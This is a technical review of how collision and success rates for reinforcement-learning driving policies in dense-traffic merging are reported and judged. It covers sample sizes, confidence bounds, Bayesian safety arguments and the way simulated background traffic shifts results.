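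A policy could plausibly get worse in traffic denser than it was trained on, but this result rests on very few crashes, and the next section discusses how little 100 episodes can establish. The traffic was also much lighter than the word "dense" suggests. One car per second across three lanes is one every 3 seconds in each lane. At about 14.5 m/s, the cars were roughly 43 m apart from front bumper to front bumper, compared with about 87 m at the training density. In the longer account, Makantasis and colleagues list heavy traffic and motorway merging among the scenarios that still need training and testing.

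When Makantasis and colleagues trained and tested the policy in SUMO, it collided in 2 to 4% of scenarios, or about once every 25 to 50 minutes. A car following SUMO's own driving rules had no collisions in the same conditions but drove 0.5 to 2.2 m/s slower. The researchers describe the policy's collision rate as prohibitive for real roads.

*Energy-Efficient Autonomous Driving Using Cognitive Driver Behavioral Models and Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger test. Li and colleagues placed each policy on a three-lane motorway with 0 to 30 other cars and ran 10,000 episodes of 200 seconds at each of the 31 traffic levels. That is about 17,000 hours of driving per policy, or 560 hours at each level, compared with 100 minutes at each density in the tests by Makantasis and colleagues. If a policy collides in 0.1% of episodes, 10,000 episodes will contain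 about ten collisions, while 100 episodes will contain none about 90% of the time. With so many episodes, Li and colleagues could plot the collision rate as a curve against traffic density.

They also plotted speed, lane changes and energy use. The most cautious simulated driver had the fewest collisions, but it never changed lanes and was the slowest. Their policy had the fewest collisions among the drivers that could change lanes. With 30 other cars, it averaged about 20.5 m/s, while a controller with hand-written rules averaged 24.5 m/s. Some of the policy's safety advantage may therefore come from driving more slowly, which a plot of collisions alone would not show.

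Li and colleagues also found that their most aggressive simulated driver often crashed in two situations. In one, it and a car in the opposite outer lane moved into the middle lane at the same time. In the other, it pulled out to overtake just as the car ahead pulled out in the same direction. It had trained only among cars that never change lanes, so it had never met either situation. When Li and colleagues removed these cases from the count, its collision rate fell significantly. Engineers can use this breakdown by collision type to see what to add to the training. The rate without these cases shouldn't replace the full rate, though, because real drivers do change lanes.

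### Safety against progress

A policy can avoid driving into anyone by keeping the car parked. Makantasis and colleagues warn that if the reward used in training gives too little weight to speed, the car may crawl or not move at all. Policies that merely avoid difficult manoeuvres are more common, and they can also have very low collision rates.

*Z-Merge* (2025) studies motorway merging in which automated cars receive information about traffic in nearby parts of the road. Its policy had a collision rate of 2.66% when 60% of the cars were automated. One baseline never exceeded 0.11%, because it only adjusted the gaps between cars and never changed lanes. Collision rate alone favours the baseline, but the two policies perform different tasks.

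Safety rules on top of a policy can have a similar effect. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (2026) tests cars that try to join a platoon, or convoy. A "safety shield" cancels a lane change if the car would be less than 2 seconds from a collision at current speeds. Two policies with this shield had no collisions and joined the platoon in 91.6 to 97.1% of attempts. The shield also cancelled some lane changes that would have succeeded, though with little time to spare. This is probably a good trade for a convoy, where a missed attempt does little harm.

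In their longer account, Makantasis and colleagues added rules that forbid the ego vehicle to change lanes when the car behind it in the new lane is faster. In 100 SUMO scenarios for each setting, collisions fell from 2–4% to zero, and the average speed dropped by at most 0.17 m/s. The trade-off may be worse at the end of a ramp. In the merge worked out earlier, the ego vehicle has to brake as the ramp runs out. Car B is then faster, so the rules forbid the merge unless B slows down at least as much. Rules that barely reduce speed when cars are 80 m apart could therefore bring the ego vehicle to a standstill when the gap is 2 m.

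These additions also affect what a collision rate can show about the learned part of a system. *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic* (2026) reports no collisions over 100 test episodes for three learning methods. In each case, a separate controller kept a safe distance to the car ahead, a check blocked risky lane changes, and an arbiter stopped two automated cars from taking the same gap. Since all three methods had the same result, it may be due more to these safeguards than to anything the policies learned.

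Some studies do check whether a system avoids collisions by stopping too much. *CoSel* (2026) tests whether roadside cameras help a car avoid pedestrians and vehicles it can't see. In some of its 72 short scenes, a pedestrian walks away from the road or there is no pedestrian. The rate of excessive stopping was 19 to 20% in every condition, so the cameras did not reduce collisions by making the car stop more often.

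*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) tests simulated pedestrians rather than a driving policy, but a merging study could usefully report its results the same way. Across 10,000 episodes, the pedestrian crossed safely in 82.3%, didn't cross in 10.2% and collided with a vehicle in 7.5%. These shares account for every episode, and the study also gives them for each traffic density.

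### A minimal results table

A study of driving in dense traffic should report at least the items in the table below. The last column applies these items to the highest traffic density in *CARGO*, where Teng, Li and Huang (2026) trained a group of automated cars to merge together from a ramp among simulated human drivers. A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, so results from several seeds help show whether the outcome was due to one lucky run.

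| What to report | Why it matters | What Teng and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| Density, as gaps or cars per kilometre, with speeds | "Dense" has no fixed meaning | 8 to 10 cars, with starting speeds of 20 to 30 m/s |
| Number and length of episodes, and distance driven | Readers can convert between rates | 300 test episodes |
| Collisions by type, with a fault rule | Different faults need different repairs | One total: a collision in 4.67% of episodes |
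| Collisions by impact speed | A bump is not a serious crash | No measure of severity |
| Timeouts and other failures, each with its own count | A pooled count can hide freezing | No separate count, but 64.33% by subtraction |
| Success rate, and speed or time over all episodes | A parked car has no collisions | Success in 31% of episodes; average speed of 21.97 m/s; merging time for successes only |
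| Number of seeds and the spread between them | One run may be lucky | Three seeds, with the spread |

By this standard, Teng and colleagues report more than many others. They define success and crashes separately, test every method on the same scenarios and point out that many episodes end in neither. But their abstract gives only relative changes for the highest density: a 66.04% higher success rate and a 56.23% lower crash rate than the best baseline on each measure. The policy succeeds in less than a third of episodes, which most readers wouldn't guess from these figures.

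The crash rate alone greatly understates how much harder the task becomes as traffic gets heavier. In the full results, the crash rate rises from 2% at low density to 2.67% at medium and 4.67% at high density, while the share of episodes with neither a crash nor a success rises from 10% to 47% and then 64%. There are 44 successful episodes for each one with a crash at low density, 19 at medium density and fewer than 7 at high density.

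The success rate is low partly because the definition of success is strict. An episode succeeds only if every car that started on the ramp merges, and at high density four or five cars start there. If four cars each had an independent 75% chance of merging, all four would merge only 32% of the time. Most cars may therefore have merged, and a per-car count would show whether they did. The policy is still clearly better than the baselines in this test. The baseline with the fewest crashes crashed in 10.67% of episodes and succeeded in 18%, so it had fewer than two successes for each crash.

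The traffic is again lighter than its label suggests. Half of the cars start on the main road and half on the ramp, spread over 220 m, which is one car every 44 to 55 m. The experiment by Saxena and colleagues had one every 4.5 to 7 m. *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic* (2026) describes a scenario as "congested" even though the slowest method averages 132.88 km/h in it, with a collision rate of 24.8%. Traffic moving at that speed isn't jammed, though the scenario may be a hard test of high-speed driving.

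*Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control* (Rahmani, Körpe and colleagues, 2026) describes its traffic more precisely. Each method was run for 1,000 episodes at each of three traffic levels at a junction without traffic lights, starting with 2, 5 or 10 other cars, and the paper gives the probability that another car appears at each time step. Its abstract also gives a relative result, 21% fewer collisions than a planner without the learned component. Readers need the absolute rates to judge whether the policy is safe, because a 21% reduction could be a fall from 10% to 7.9% of episodes or from 1% to 0.79%.

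A table should also state the density used in training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) trains its policy at a medium density on a two-lane road and tests it at every density level. If researchers train and test at a single density, their collision rate can't show whether the policy still works when the gaps between cars shrink.

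## How many episodes or miles make a collision rate believable?

Several policies in the previous section drove 100 test episodes without a collision, but their true collision rates may still be well above zero. Suppose a policy collides with probability p in each episode, and the episodes are independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds in another. It then completes n episodes without a collision with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If we set this probability to 5% and solve for p, we get:

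p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a policy completes n episodes without a collision, the upper confidence bound is the highest true collision rate still compatible with that result at a stated confidence level, here 95%. For 100 episodes the bound is 2.95%, because a policy with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing them all without a collision. The bound is close to 3/n unless n is very small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 collision-free episodes, and lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

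The motorway policy of Makantasis and colleagues had no collisions in 100 one-minute episodes at the density it trained on, but its true rate there could be as high as one collision every 34 minutes of driving. In another 100 episodes at twice that density, it had two collisions, so its true rate could be as high as 6.2% of episodes, or about one collision every 16 minutes. Even if density made no difference, both collisions would fall in the denser set about a quarter of the time.

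### Telling two policies apart

In the hardest setting tested by Saxena and colleagues, the learned policy succeeded in 80% of episodes and the planner with a neural predictor in 81%. With 100 episodes each, these results are compatible with true success rates of about 71 to 87% for the policy and 72 to 87% for the planner. (Each range contains every true rate p for which the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors of p, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) and n is the number of episodes.) The results differ by only one episode, so they don't show which method is better.

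To find out how many episodes would be enough, we can use a standard approximation for the number needed per policy:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 allows a 5% chance of declaring a difference where there is none, and gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Telling 80% from 81% takes about 25,000 episodes per policy. Detecting that one policy has half the collision rate of another is easier, but the number depends heavily on how rare collisions are:

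| True collision rates | Episodes needed per policy | Expected collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 430 | 43 and 22 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 | 46 and 23 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 47,000 | 47 and 24 |

The last column is nearly constant. A convincing comparison needs roughly 45 collisions from the worse policy, so each tenfold improvement in safety makes the experiment about ten times as long.

Some published differences pass this kind of test. At the highest density, the policy of Teng and colleagues crashed in 14 of 300 episodes, compared with 32 for the baseline with the fewest crashes. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. Whether the 21% reduction that Rahmani and colleagues report also passes depends on the absolute rates. Detecting a fall from 10% to 7.9% would take about 2,900 episodes per method, while detecting a fall from 1% to 0.79% would take about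 32,000. They ran 3,000 across their three traffic levels. Running both policies through the same starting situations can reduce the number of episodes needed, because neither policy can get harder situations by chance.

### From episodes to miles

The earlier formula also works for road data, with miles in place of episodes. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate its reliability. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a failure, n failure-free miles give confidence C = 1 − Rⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that its crash rate is no higher than 3 per million miles, a fleet needs to drive about one million miles without a crash. That rate lies between the two estimates Kalra and Paddock use for American drivers, which are 1.9 reported crashes per million miles and 3.8 when unreported crashes are included.

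Deaths are far rarer, at 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013, so the same confidence requires 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock's results by severity are:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles to show a rate no higher | Miles to measure the rate to within 20% | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
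|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million | 65 million |

Measuring a rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires about 96 events, since (1.96/0.2)² = 96. At the human death rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record 96 deaths. The last column assumes that the fleet is 20% safer and that the test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the fleet were only 5% safer, it would have to drive 215 billion miles for the same chance.

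The most quoted requirement is 275 million miles without a death, which a car only as safe as a human driver would usually fail to meet. Such a car would average three deaths over that distance and have only a 5% chance of none. A car twice as safe would have a 22% chance of passing, and a car ten times as safe would have a 74% chance. Allowing one death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

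Even these distances are optimistic, because Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as exactly known, when it is an estimate that changes over time. The American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

Derek Jones objected that the calculation's fleet of 100 cars is arbitrary, because 100,000 cars each driving for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini, a researcher in software reliability, replied on a mailing list for safety engineers that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify mass use before it begins, a question a company can't answer by using a mass fleet (Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). Jones's arithmetic is right, though, and it matters for fleets that are already large.

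### Which miles, and which episodes

When the same mailing list discussed the million-mile figure, Thomas (2016) added in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that the cars must meet the same range of conditions as the human drivers, and with the same frequency. This is a severe restriction for congested traffic. If 5% of a fleet's million crash-free miles were in congested traffic, the fleet has only 50,000 such miles. The bound for congested traffic is then 60 crashes per million miles, compared with 3 overall.

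The mix of episodes affects the collision rate in simulation too. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) defines the failure rate as a weighted sum, θ = Σ θᵢ Opᵢ, where θᵢ is the failure rate in one type of situation and Opᵢ is how often that type occurs in real use. Suppose a policy collides in 4% of tight merges and 0.1% of other situations. A test with equal numbers of each gives a collision rate of 2.05%. The rate is 0.49% on a route where one situation in ten is a tight merge, and 2.44% where six in ten are. Researchers who deliberately oversample dangerous situations therefore have to reweight the results by how often each type occurs in real use, as in importance sampling.

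Running more episodes also doesn't correct for differences between the simulator and the road. In an invented example in the same study, 50,000 simulated scenarios put the simulator's near-miss rate between 2.69% and 2.98%. But a comparison with 500 road scenarios established only that the simulated and real estimates agree to within 2 percentage points, so the real rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 5%.

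### Episodes that fail together

The formulas so far assume independent trials. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which failures can cluster. A test fails with probability p overall, but with probability λ if the test before it failed. The probability of a clean run of n tests is then:

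(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p)]ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals p, the tests are independent and this reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. For a policy that fails in 3% of episodes, the chance of a clean run of 100 changes as follows:

| Chance that a failure follows a failure (λ) | Chance of no failures in 100 episodes |
|---|---|
| 3% (independent) | 5% |
| 50% | 21% |
| 90% | 71% |
| 100% | 97% |

When failures cluster, a bad policy can still be likely to finish a test without failing, because the test may not hit a cluster. Salako and Zhao warn that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

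Driving episodes often share causes of failure. For example, a policy that can't handle a particular ramp may fail in every episode on that map. If a study runs ten episodes on each of ten maps and the map completely determines the outcome, the study has only ten independent trials. If it observes no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% of maps. Usually the map only partly determines the outcome. A common correction divides the number of episodes by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of episodes per map and ρ is the correlation between outcomes on the same map. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.2, 100 episodes count as about 36 independent episodes, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3% to 8%. If both the policy and the simulator are deterministic, repeating an episode with the same random seed adds no information.

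Training adds another source of variation, because reinforcement learning can produce quite different policies from the same code when only the random seed changes. Suppose three training runs produce policies that collide in 1%, 2% and 6% of episodes, with each rate measured exactly. The average is 3%, but with only three runs, the 95% interval for the method's average extends from zero to almost 10%. More training runs would narrow this interval, but more test episodes would not. A company that deploys a single trained policy can ignore this variation and test that policy directly, but it would need to test any newly trained policy separately.

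### Stopping when the results look good

Suppose a policy collides in 2% of episodes. A team tests it until it collides, makes a small repair that has no effect, and restarts the count from zero. Each attempt has a 13% chance of reaching 100 clean episodes, and the chance that at least one of ten attempts does is 76%. If the team reports only the successful attempt, readers will calculate a bound of 3% from a clean run that is very weak evidence, because the team kept restarting until it got one.

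Comparisons between policies have the same problem. If two policies are equally good, and a researcher tests for a significant difference at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as one appears, the chance of wrongly declaring one policy better is about 14% instead of 5%. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) point out that robotics researchers are especially prone to this error because they typically run only 10 to 60 trials per setting and see the results one at a time. If they add trials after an inconclusive result, the stated error rate of a conventional test no longer holds.

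Snyder and colleagues' alternative is a test designed for repeated checking. The researcher first sets the maximum number of trials and the acceptable chance of wrongly declaring one policy better. After each pair of trials, the researcher checks whether the evidence is strong enough to declare a winner. If it isn't, testing continues, and if the maximum is reached without enough evidence, the test ends with no winner. The thresholds are strict enough to keep the total chance of a false winner across all checks within the chosen limit. The method needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier methods of this kind. It was tested on robot arms, but it applies to any policy with a pass-or-fail outcome, so a study of merging could use it directly.

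### Software updates

A mileage calculation also assumes that the car stays the same throughout the test. Koopman (2025), in the mailing-list discussion that included Strigini, warns that every software update, possibly weekly, and every change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* adds new equipment and expansion into new areas to the list of such changes.

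Suppose a fleet of 100 cars drives day and night at 25 mph and receives an update every week, so it covers 420,000 miles between updates. If only the miles since the last update count, a week without a crash gives an upper bound of about 7 crashes per million miles, nearly four times the reported human rate. Even decades of driving like this would not show that any version is as safe as a human driver, because the count restarts with each update.

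Counting all earlier miles is too generous if the company retrained the policy, but an update that only changed the colour of a screen is no reason to discard them all. Ladkin, replying to Koopman, sees nothing dated in Kalra and Paddock's questions or calculations, and thinks similar ones would hold in a Bayesian framework. He and Koopman can both be right, because the calculation gives the distance needed for an unchanging car, and engineers need a further argument to connect one version with the next.

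### Adding what engineers already believe

According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025), a driving policy must have fewer than 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour to match the average human driver in Germany. By the rule of 3/n, showing this takes 300,000 accident-free hours. Popov and colleagues consider it impractical to rely on test driving alone before mass deployment, because of the cost and possibly the danger to the public. They conclude that a manufacturer needs some basis for confidence before the long test begins.

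Bayesian inference can combine such confidence with the miles driven. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as results arrive. But nobody can justify a complete prior for a new car, and when there are few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior's exact shape. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the car meets a target. Among the priors that fit this belief, the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the final claim.

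In the main example, the claim is that the car causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the rate for human drivers. Before any road testing, the engineers are 90% confident that the car's rate is at least 100 times lower. For a record with no deaths, the worst prior consistent with that belief puts 90% of the probability at exactly one hundredth of the human rate. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate, where an unacceptable car is hardest to detect.

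The car is then either good or bad, with odds of 9 to 1 that it is good. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. Over 69 million miles, a good car has a 99.2% chance of causing no deaths and a bad car a 47% chance. Driving that far without a death therefore multiplies the odds by 99.2/47, also about 2.1, so 69 million miles are enough, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

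For other starting beliefs, the required distance is ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε), where θ is the prior confidence, p is the claimed rate and ε is the target. The results for 10% and 90% below are those of Zhao and colleagues, and the other two follow from the formula:

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
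| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

The last row shows an obvious objection to the method. If engineers begin with 95% confidence that the car is far safer than a human driver, they already have 95% confidence that it is at least as safe, and need no road test. An engineer can remove 69 million miles of required driving just by stating a starting confidence of 95% instead of 90%. Strigini, who helped develop the method, accepts that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on the confidence before it. In the 2025 study of scenario-based testing, he and his co-authors call the choice of suitable priors for autonomous vehicles an open problem.

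A single death can overturn a favourable prior. If one occurred during those 69 million miles, the odds between the same two cars would drop from 19 to 1 in favour of the good car to about 5 to 1 against it, because the good car should almost never cause a death. The full method gives even lower confidence, since it chooses the worst prior again once the result is known. In another example, Zhao and colleagues need 3.9 billion miles with one death to support a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles. This assumes that no car can have a death rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. With a minimum of 10⁻¹³ instead, the requirement would be about 2.8 billion miles, and nobody has data that could decide between the two minimums.

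After a software update, the test mileage needed also depends on how confident engineers are that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death. If engineers are certain that version B is no worse, B needs no further testing. At 99% confidence, B needs about 19 million death-free miles of its own, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure is more than A needed from scratch, because the engineers had direct confidence in A's design, while for B they have only the comparison with A. More miles with A don't always reduce the testing B needs. After a long enough clean record, the small possibility that A is extremely safe and B is worse starts to matter most, and B needs more testing again.

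The method is still useful because it makes explicit the prior belief that an argument depends on. A company that says its simulations and 69 million clean miles together show parity is in effect claiming something like the 90% prior confidence, and a regulator can ask what supports it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the support could come from a simple safety monitor that overrides the learned system and that engineers can verify by conventional means. Such a monitor is a reasonable basis for confidence in the car as a whole, but it doesn't show how well the learned policy drives, and a policy without one has much less to support a strong prior.

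A cautious prior doesn't make up for poor records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study logs that record when a safety monitor was wrong but not whether it braked unnecessarily or failed to brake when needed. They find that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively. They also describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues that relies less on a strong prior belief. Under this proposal, a company limits deployment at first to keep the early risk small, then expands in stages as safe driving justifies more confidence.

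## Does the result depend on how the other vehicles behave?

Yes, the other vehicles' behavior often changes the result by more than the difference between two competing policies. Cornelisse and colleagues trained a policy with self-play and 30 hours of human driving, then tested it on 10,000 unseen scenarios. When copies of the policy drove the other cars, its collision rate rounded to 0.0%. When the other cars replayed recorded human driving, it caused a collision in 0.8% of scenarios, or about one every 11 km if it averages 10 m/s. Running more episodes would make both rates more precise but would not remove the difference between them.

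### Four kinds of background traffic

Replayed cars repeat what real drivers did, but they can't respond to the ego vehicle and may hit it from behind. Replay can also make the test too easy. If a driver in the recording slowed to let the original car merge, the replayed car slows again, even if the ego vehicle did nothing to prompt it.

Cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) react only to the car ahead. Learned agents are neural networks that predict what a human driver would do next. One of them, SMART, chooses half a second of movement at a time for every car in the scene. Learned agents can react in varied ways, but they also make mistakes. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) report in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* that agents from the top two entries in Waymo's 2024 contest for realistic simulated traffic collided in 5 to 6% of scenarios,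 while the human drivers in the recordings almost never did. When a policy collides with a learned agent, the agent may therefore be at fault.

Copies of the policy also react, and they usually drive competently, but they share its conventions. If two copies reach a gap together, both may have learned that the car slightly ahead goes first, but a human driver may not have learned this convention.

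*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) compares these kinds of traffic on Waymo's realism score. On a set of 1,000 difficult scenes, the recordings scored 0.80, SMART 0.74, IDM 0.67, a simple self-play policy 0.64 and random driving 0.41. The score measures resemblance to the recording, which isn't quite the same as realism. In an example from *SPACeR*, an agent drives straight on where the recorded driver turned into a car park, and it gets a low score for its use of the map although it stays on the road.

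### The Intelligent Driver Model

Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published the model in 2000. It sets a car's acceleration as:

dv/dt = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

where the desired gap is:

s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, s is its gap to the car ahead, and Δv is how fast it is closing that gap. The other symbols are settings:

- a is the maximum acceleration and b is a comfortable rate of braking.
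- v₀ is the speed the driver wants on an empty road.
- δ, usually 4, controls how late the car eases off as it approaches that speed.
- s₀ is the gap the driver keeps when stationary.
- T is the time gap the driver keeps when moving.

On an empty road, the last term in the brackets vanishes, and a car's acceleration falls from nearly a at low speed to zero at v₀. When a car is too close to the one ahead, the last term is the largest and the car brakes. For example, if a slow car has half its desired gap, the term equals 4 and the car brakes at about 3a.

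The settings determine whether the traffic is congested. With common values of s₀ = 2 m and T = 1 s, a car at 5 m/s keeps a gap of about 7 m. The ego vehicle needed less than that in the earlier merge, so it would fit without another car making room. If cars with these settings start 2 m apart, they brake until the gaps widen. Keeping 2 m gaps at 5 m/s requires extreme settings, such as s₀ = 1 m and T = 0.2 s.

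The formula also has no term for a neighbouring car that edges towards the lane marking. An IDM car does not respond to the neighbour until the simulator counts it as the car ahead, and then it yields, however aggressively the neighbour cut in. A policy trained in this traffic can learn that signalling its intention is useless and that forcing its way in always works.

### One cut-in under replay and under IDM

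Suppose car B is following car A, both at 5 m/s, with an 8 m gap between them. The ego vehicle, which is 4 m long and also travelling at 5 m/s, moves into the middle of the gap, leaving 2 m in front and 2 m behind. In the recording, the gap was empty, and B's driver closed it to 2 m by speeding up to 6 m/s for six seconds.

Under replay, B speeds up again and hits the ego vehicle from behind after two seconds. Moving up to A's bumper only delays the crash to four seconds, so the ego vehicle has to leave the lane to avoid it.

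Under IDM, with s₀ = 2 m, T = 1 s, v₀ = 15 m/s and a = 1 m/s², B suddenly has a gap of 2 m, while its desired gap is 7 m. The formula gives an acceleration of 1 − 0.01 − 12.25, or about −11 m/s². An ordinary car cannot brake that hard, but any braking prevents the collision because the two cars start at the same speed, so the episode counts as a clean merge.

The ego vehicle did the same thing in both runs. The replay result is too harsh because most human drivers would have seen the ego vehicle and stopped speeding up. With IDM, the result is too lenient because emergency braking by B counts as a success. A learned agent might yield in some runs and not in others, and a copy of the policy might have slowed down before the ego vehicle moved over.

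The result also depends on the rule for assigning blame. Cornelisse and colleagues blame the ego vehicle only if the other car is in front and the ego vehicle is moving towards it, so they would not blame it for the replayed crash. Distelzweig and colleagues also blame an ego vehicle that is hit from behind or from the side while changing lanes, so they would blame it for this crash only if it was still changing lanes when B hit it.

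### The same policies in both kinds of traffic

Cornelisse and colleagues selected the 200 test scenarios in which the ego vehicle's recorded path crossed other paths most often, and ran each policy ten times in each. The table below shows the share of runs that had a collision for policies trained on 50,000 scenes. The original table labels one kind of traffic "HR" without explaining it, but the HR figures match the human-replay results in the paper's text.

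| Training | IDM: any collision | IDM: at fault | Replay: any collision | Replay: at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 7.6% | 3.8% | 8.7% | 4.9% |
| With 30 minutes of human data | 5.6% | 2.8% | 6.0% | 2.6% |
| With 3 hours | 6.5% | 3.6% | 5.2% | 2.8% |
| With 30 hours | 5.2% | 2.2% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Training on thirty minutes of human data nearly halved the at-fault rate in replayed traffic, but lowered it by only about a quarter in IDM traffic. That makes sense if the policy learned human conventions, which IDM cars don't follow. Smaller differences in the table are weak evidence, because the stated standard errors are 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points and may be too low. They appear to treat the 2,000 runs as independent, although the runs come from only 200 scenes.

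The self-play policy was in a collision without being at fault in 3.8% of runs in both kinds of traffic, even though IDM cars always yield to a car ahead. A likely reason is that an IDM car follows the centre of its lane and reacts only to what is ahead in it, so it can drive into the side of a car that crosses its path.

The self-play policy's collisions are also more severe. In 10,000 random scenarios with replayed traffic, 23% of its at-fault collisions (about 50) changed its speed by more than 15 mph, compared with 2% (about one) for a policy that uses human data. The self-play policy drives very fast, finishing its episodes in 3.8 seconds on average instead of 6.4. Copies of the policy can cope with that speed, but replayed human drivers can't move out of the way because they follow recorded paths.

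Policies that trained only among replayed cars were at fault in 0.2 to 0.3% of scenarios in replayed traffic, but in 0.8 to 1.2% when copies of themselves drove the other cars. In both experiments, each policy did best in the kind of traffic it had trained in.

### What Gigaflow's 3 million kilometres mean

Gigaflow's figure of more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents looks superhuman. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 800,000 km for American drivers, and one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. Taken at face value, these figures would make Gigaflow nearly four times as safe by the first comparison and 120 times as safe by the second.

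However, the simulated collision rate comes from a policy driving among copies of itself, while the human rates come from people driving among strangers. Suppose a policy collides in 1 merge out of 100,000 when the other driver yields, and in 1 out of 20 when the other driver doesn't. If its copies always yield, a test among copies gives a rate of 1 in 100,000. If human drivers yield nine times out of ten, the rate on the road is about 1 in 200, or 500 times as high. A longer test among copies wouldn't reveal the higher rate, because every copy would still yield.

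Gigaflow's designers did a lot to make the copies less alike. During training, each car received its own reward weights, so some drove cautiously and others assertively. Some cars were also "blind" to other road users and could not yield to them. Distelzweig and colleagues consider the approach highly effective, though it requires a lot of computation, since training took ten days. The approach probably prepares a policy for human traffic much better than plain self-play does.

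But one network still drove all the cars in Gigaflow. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, add that Gigaflow's pedestrians and cyclists moved according to the same dynamics as its cars. Their system, which gives each type of road user its own dynamics and rewards, scored 0.631 on the 2023 version of Waymo's realism test, compared with 0.619 for Gigaflow. When they gave all road users the same dynamics and rewards, their score fell to 0.604. The differences are small, but they suggest that variety among road users matters as well as the distance driven.

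The 3 million km between crashes is good evidence that Gigaflow's policy rarely makes mistakes in traffic that behaves like the traffic it was trained in. It doesn't establish the policy's crash rate among human drivers. If that rate were ten times higher, the policy would still drive 300,000 km between crashes, but if it were 1,000 times higher, the distance would be only 3,000 km. Only a test in different traffic can show which figure is closer.

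### Partners unlike those in training

Distelzweig and colleagues built a test, BehaviorBench, with eight kinds of background traffic. In one experiment, they followed a self-play policy through 100 billion steps of training. Its at-fault collision rate among self-play cars was close to zero throughout. In traffic simulated with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the rate was about ten times as high and didn't improve steadily with more training. A more detailed reward widened the gap between the two rates.

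They also compared complete planners. A planner scores zero in a scenario if it causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise, its score depends on comfort and lane-keeping. The table below gives average scores out of 100 on the 1,000 difficult scenes. PDM is a planner with hand-written rules.

| Background traffic | Self-play policy | SMART | PDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play cars | 59.5 | 33.3 | 29.1 |
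| IDM | 46.7 | 27.7 | 24.0 |
| SMART | 48.5 | 36.2 | 30.4 |
| Replay | 38.8 | 37.7 | 20.6 |
| Aggressive learned cars | 58.4 | 34.9 | 34.0 |
| Cautious learned cars | 44.3 | 21.5 | 16.5 |

The self-play policy beats SMART by 26 points among self-play cars but by only 1 point in replayed traffic. A researcher who tested in only one of these settings would report either a clear win or a near tie.

All three planners did worse among cautious cars than among aggressive ones. Distelzweig and colleagues attribute PDM's worse results to yielding cars that block its way. Another possible reason is that the simulator removes each car when it reaches its goal, so aggressive drivers may clear the road sooner.

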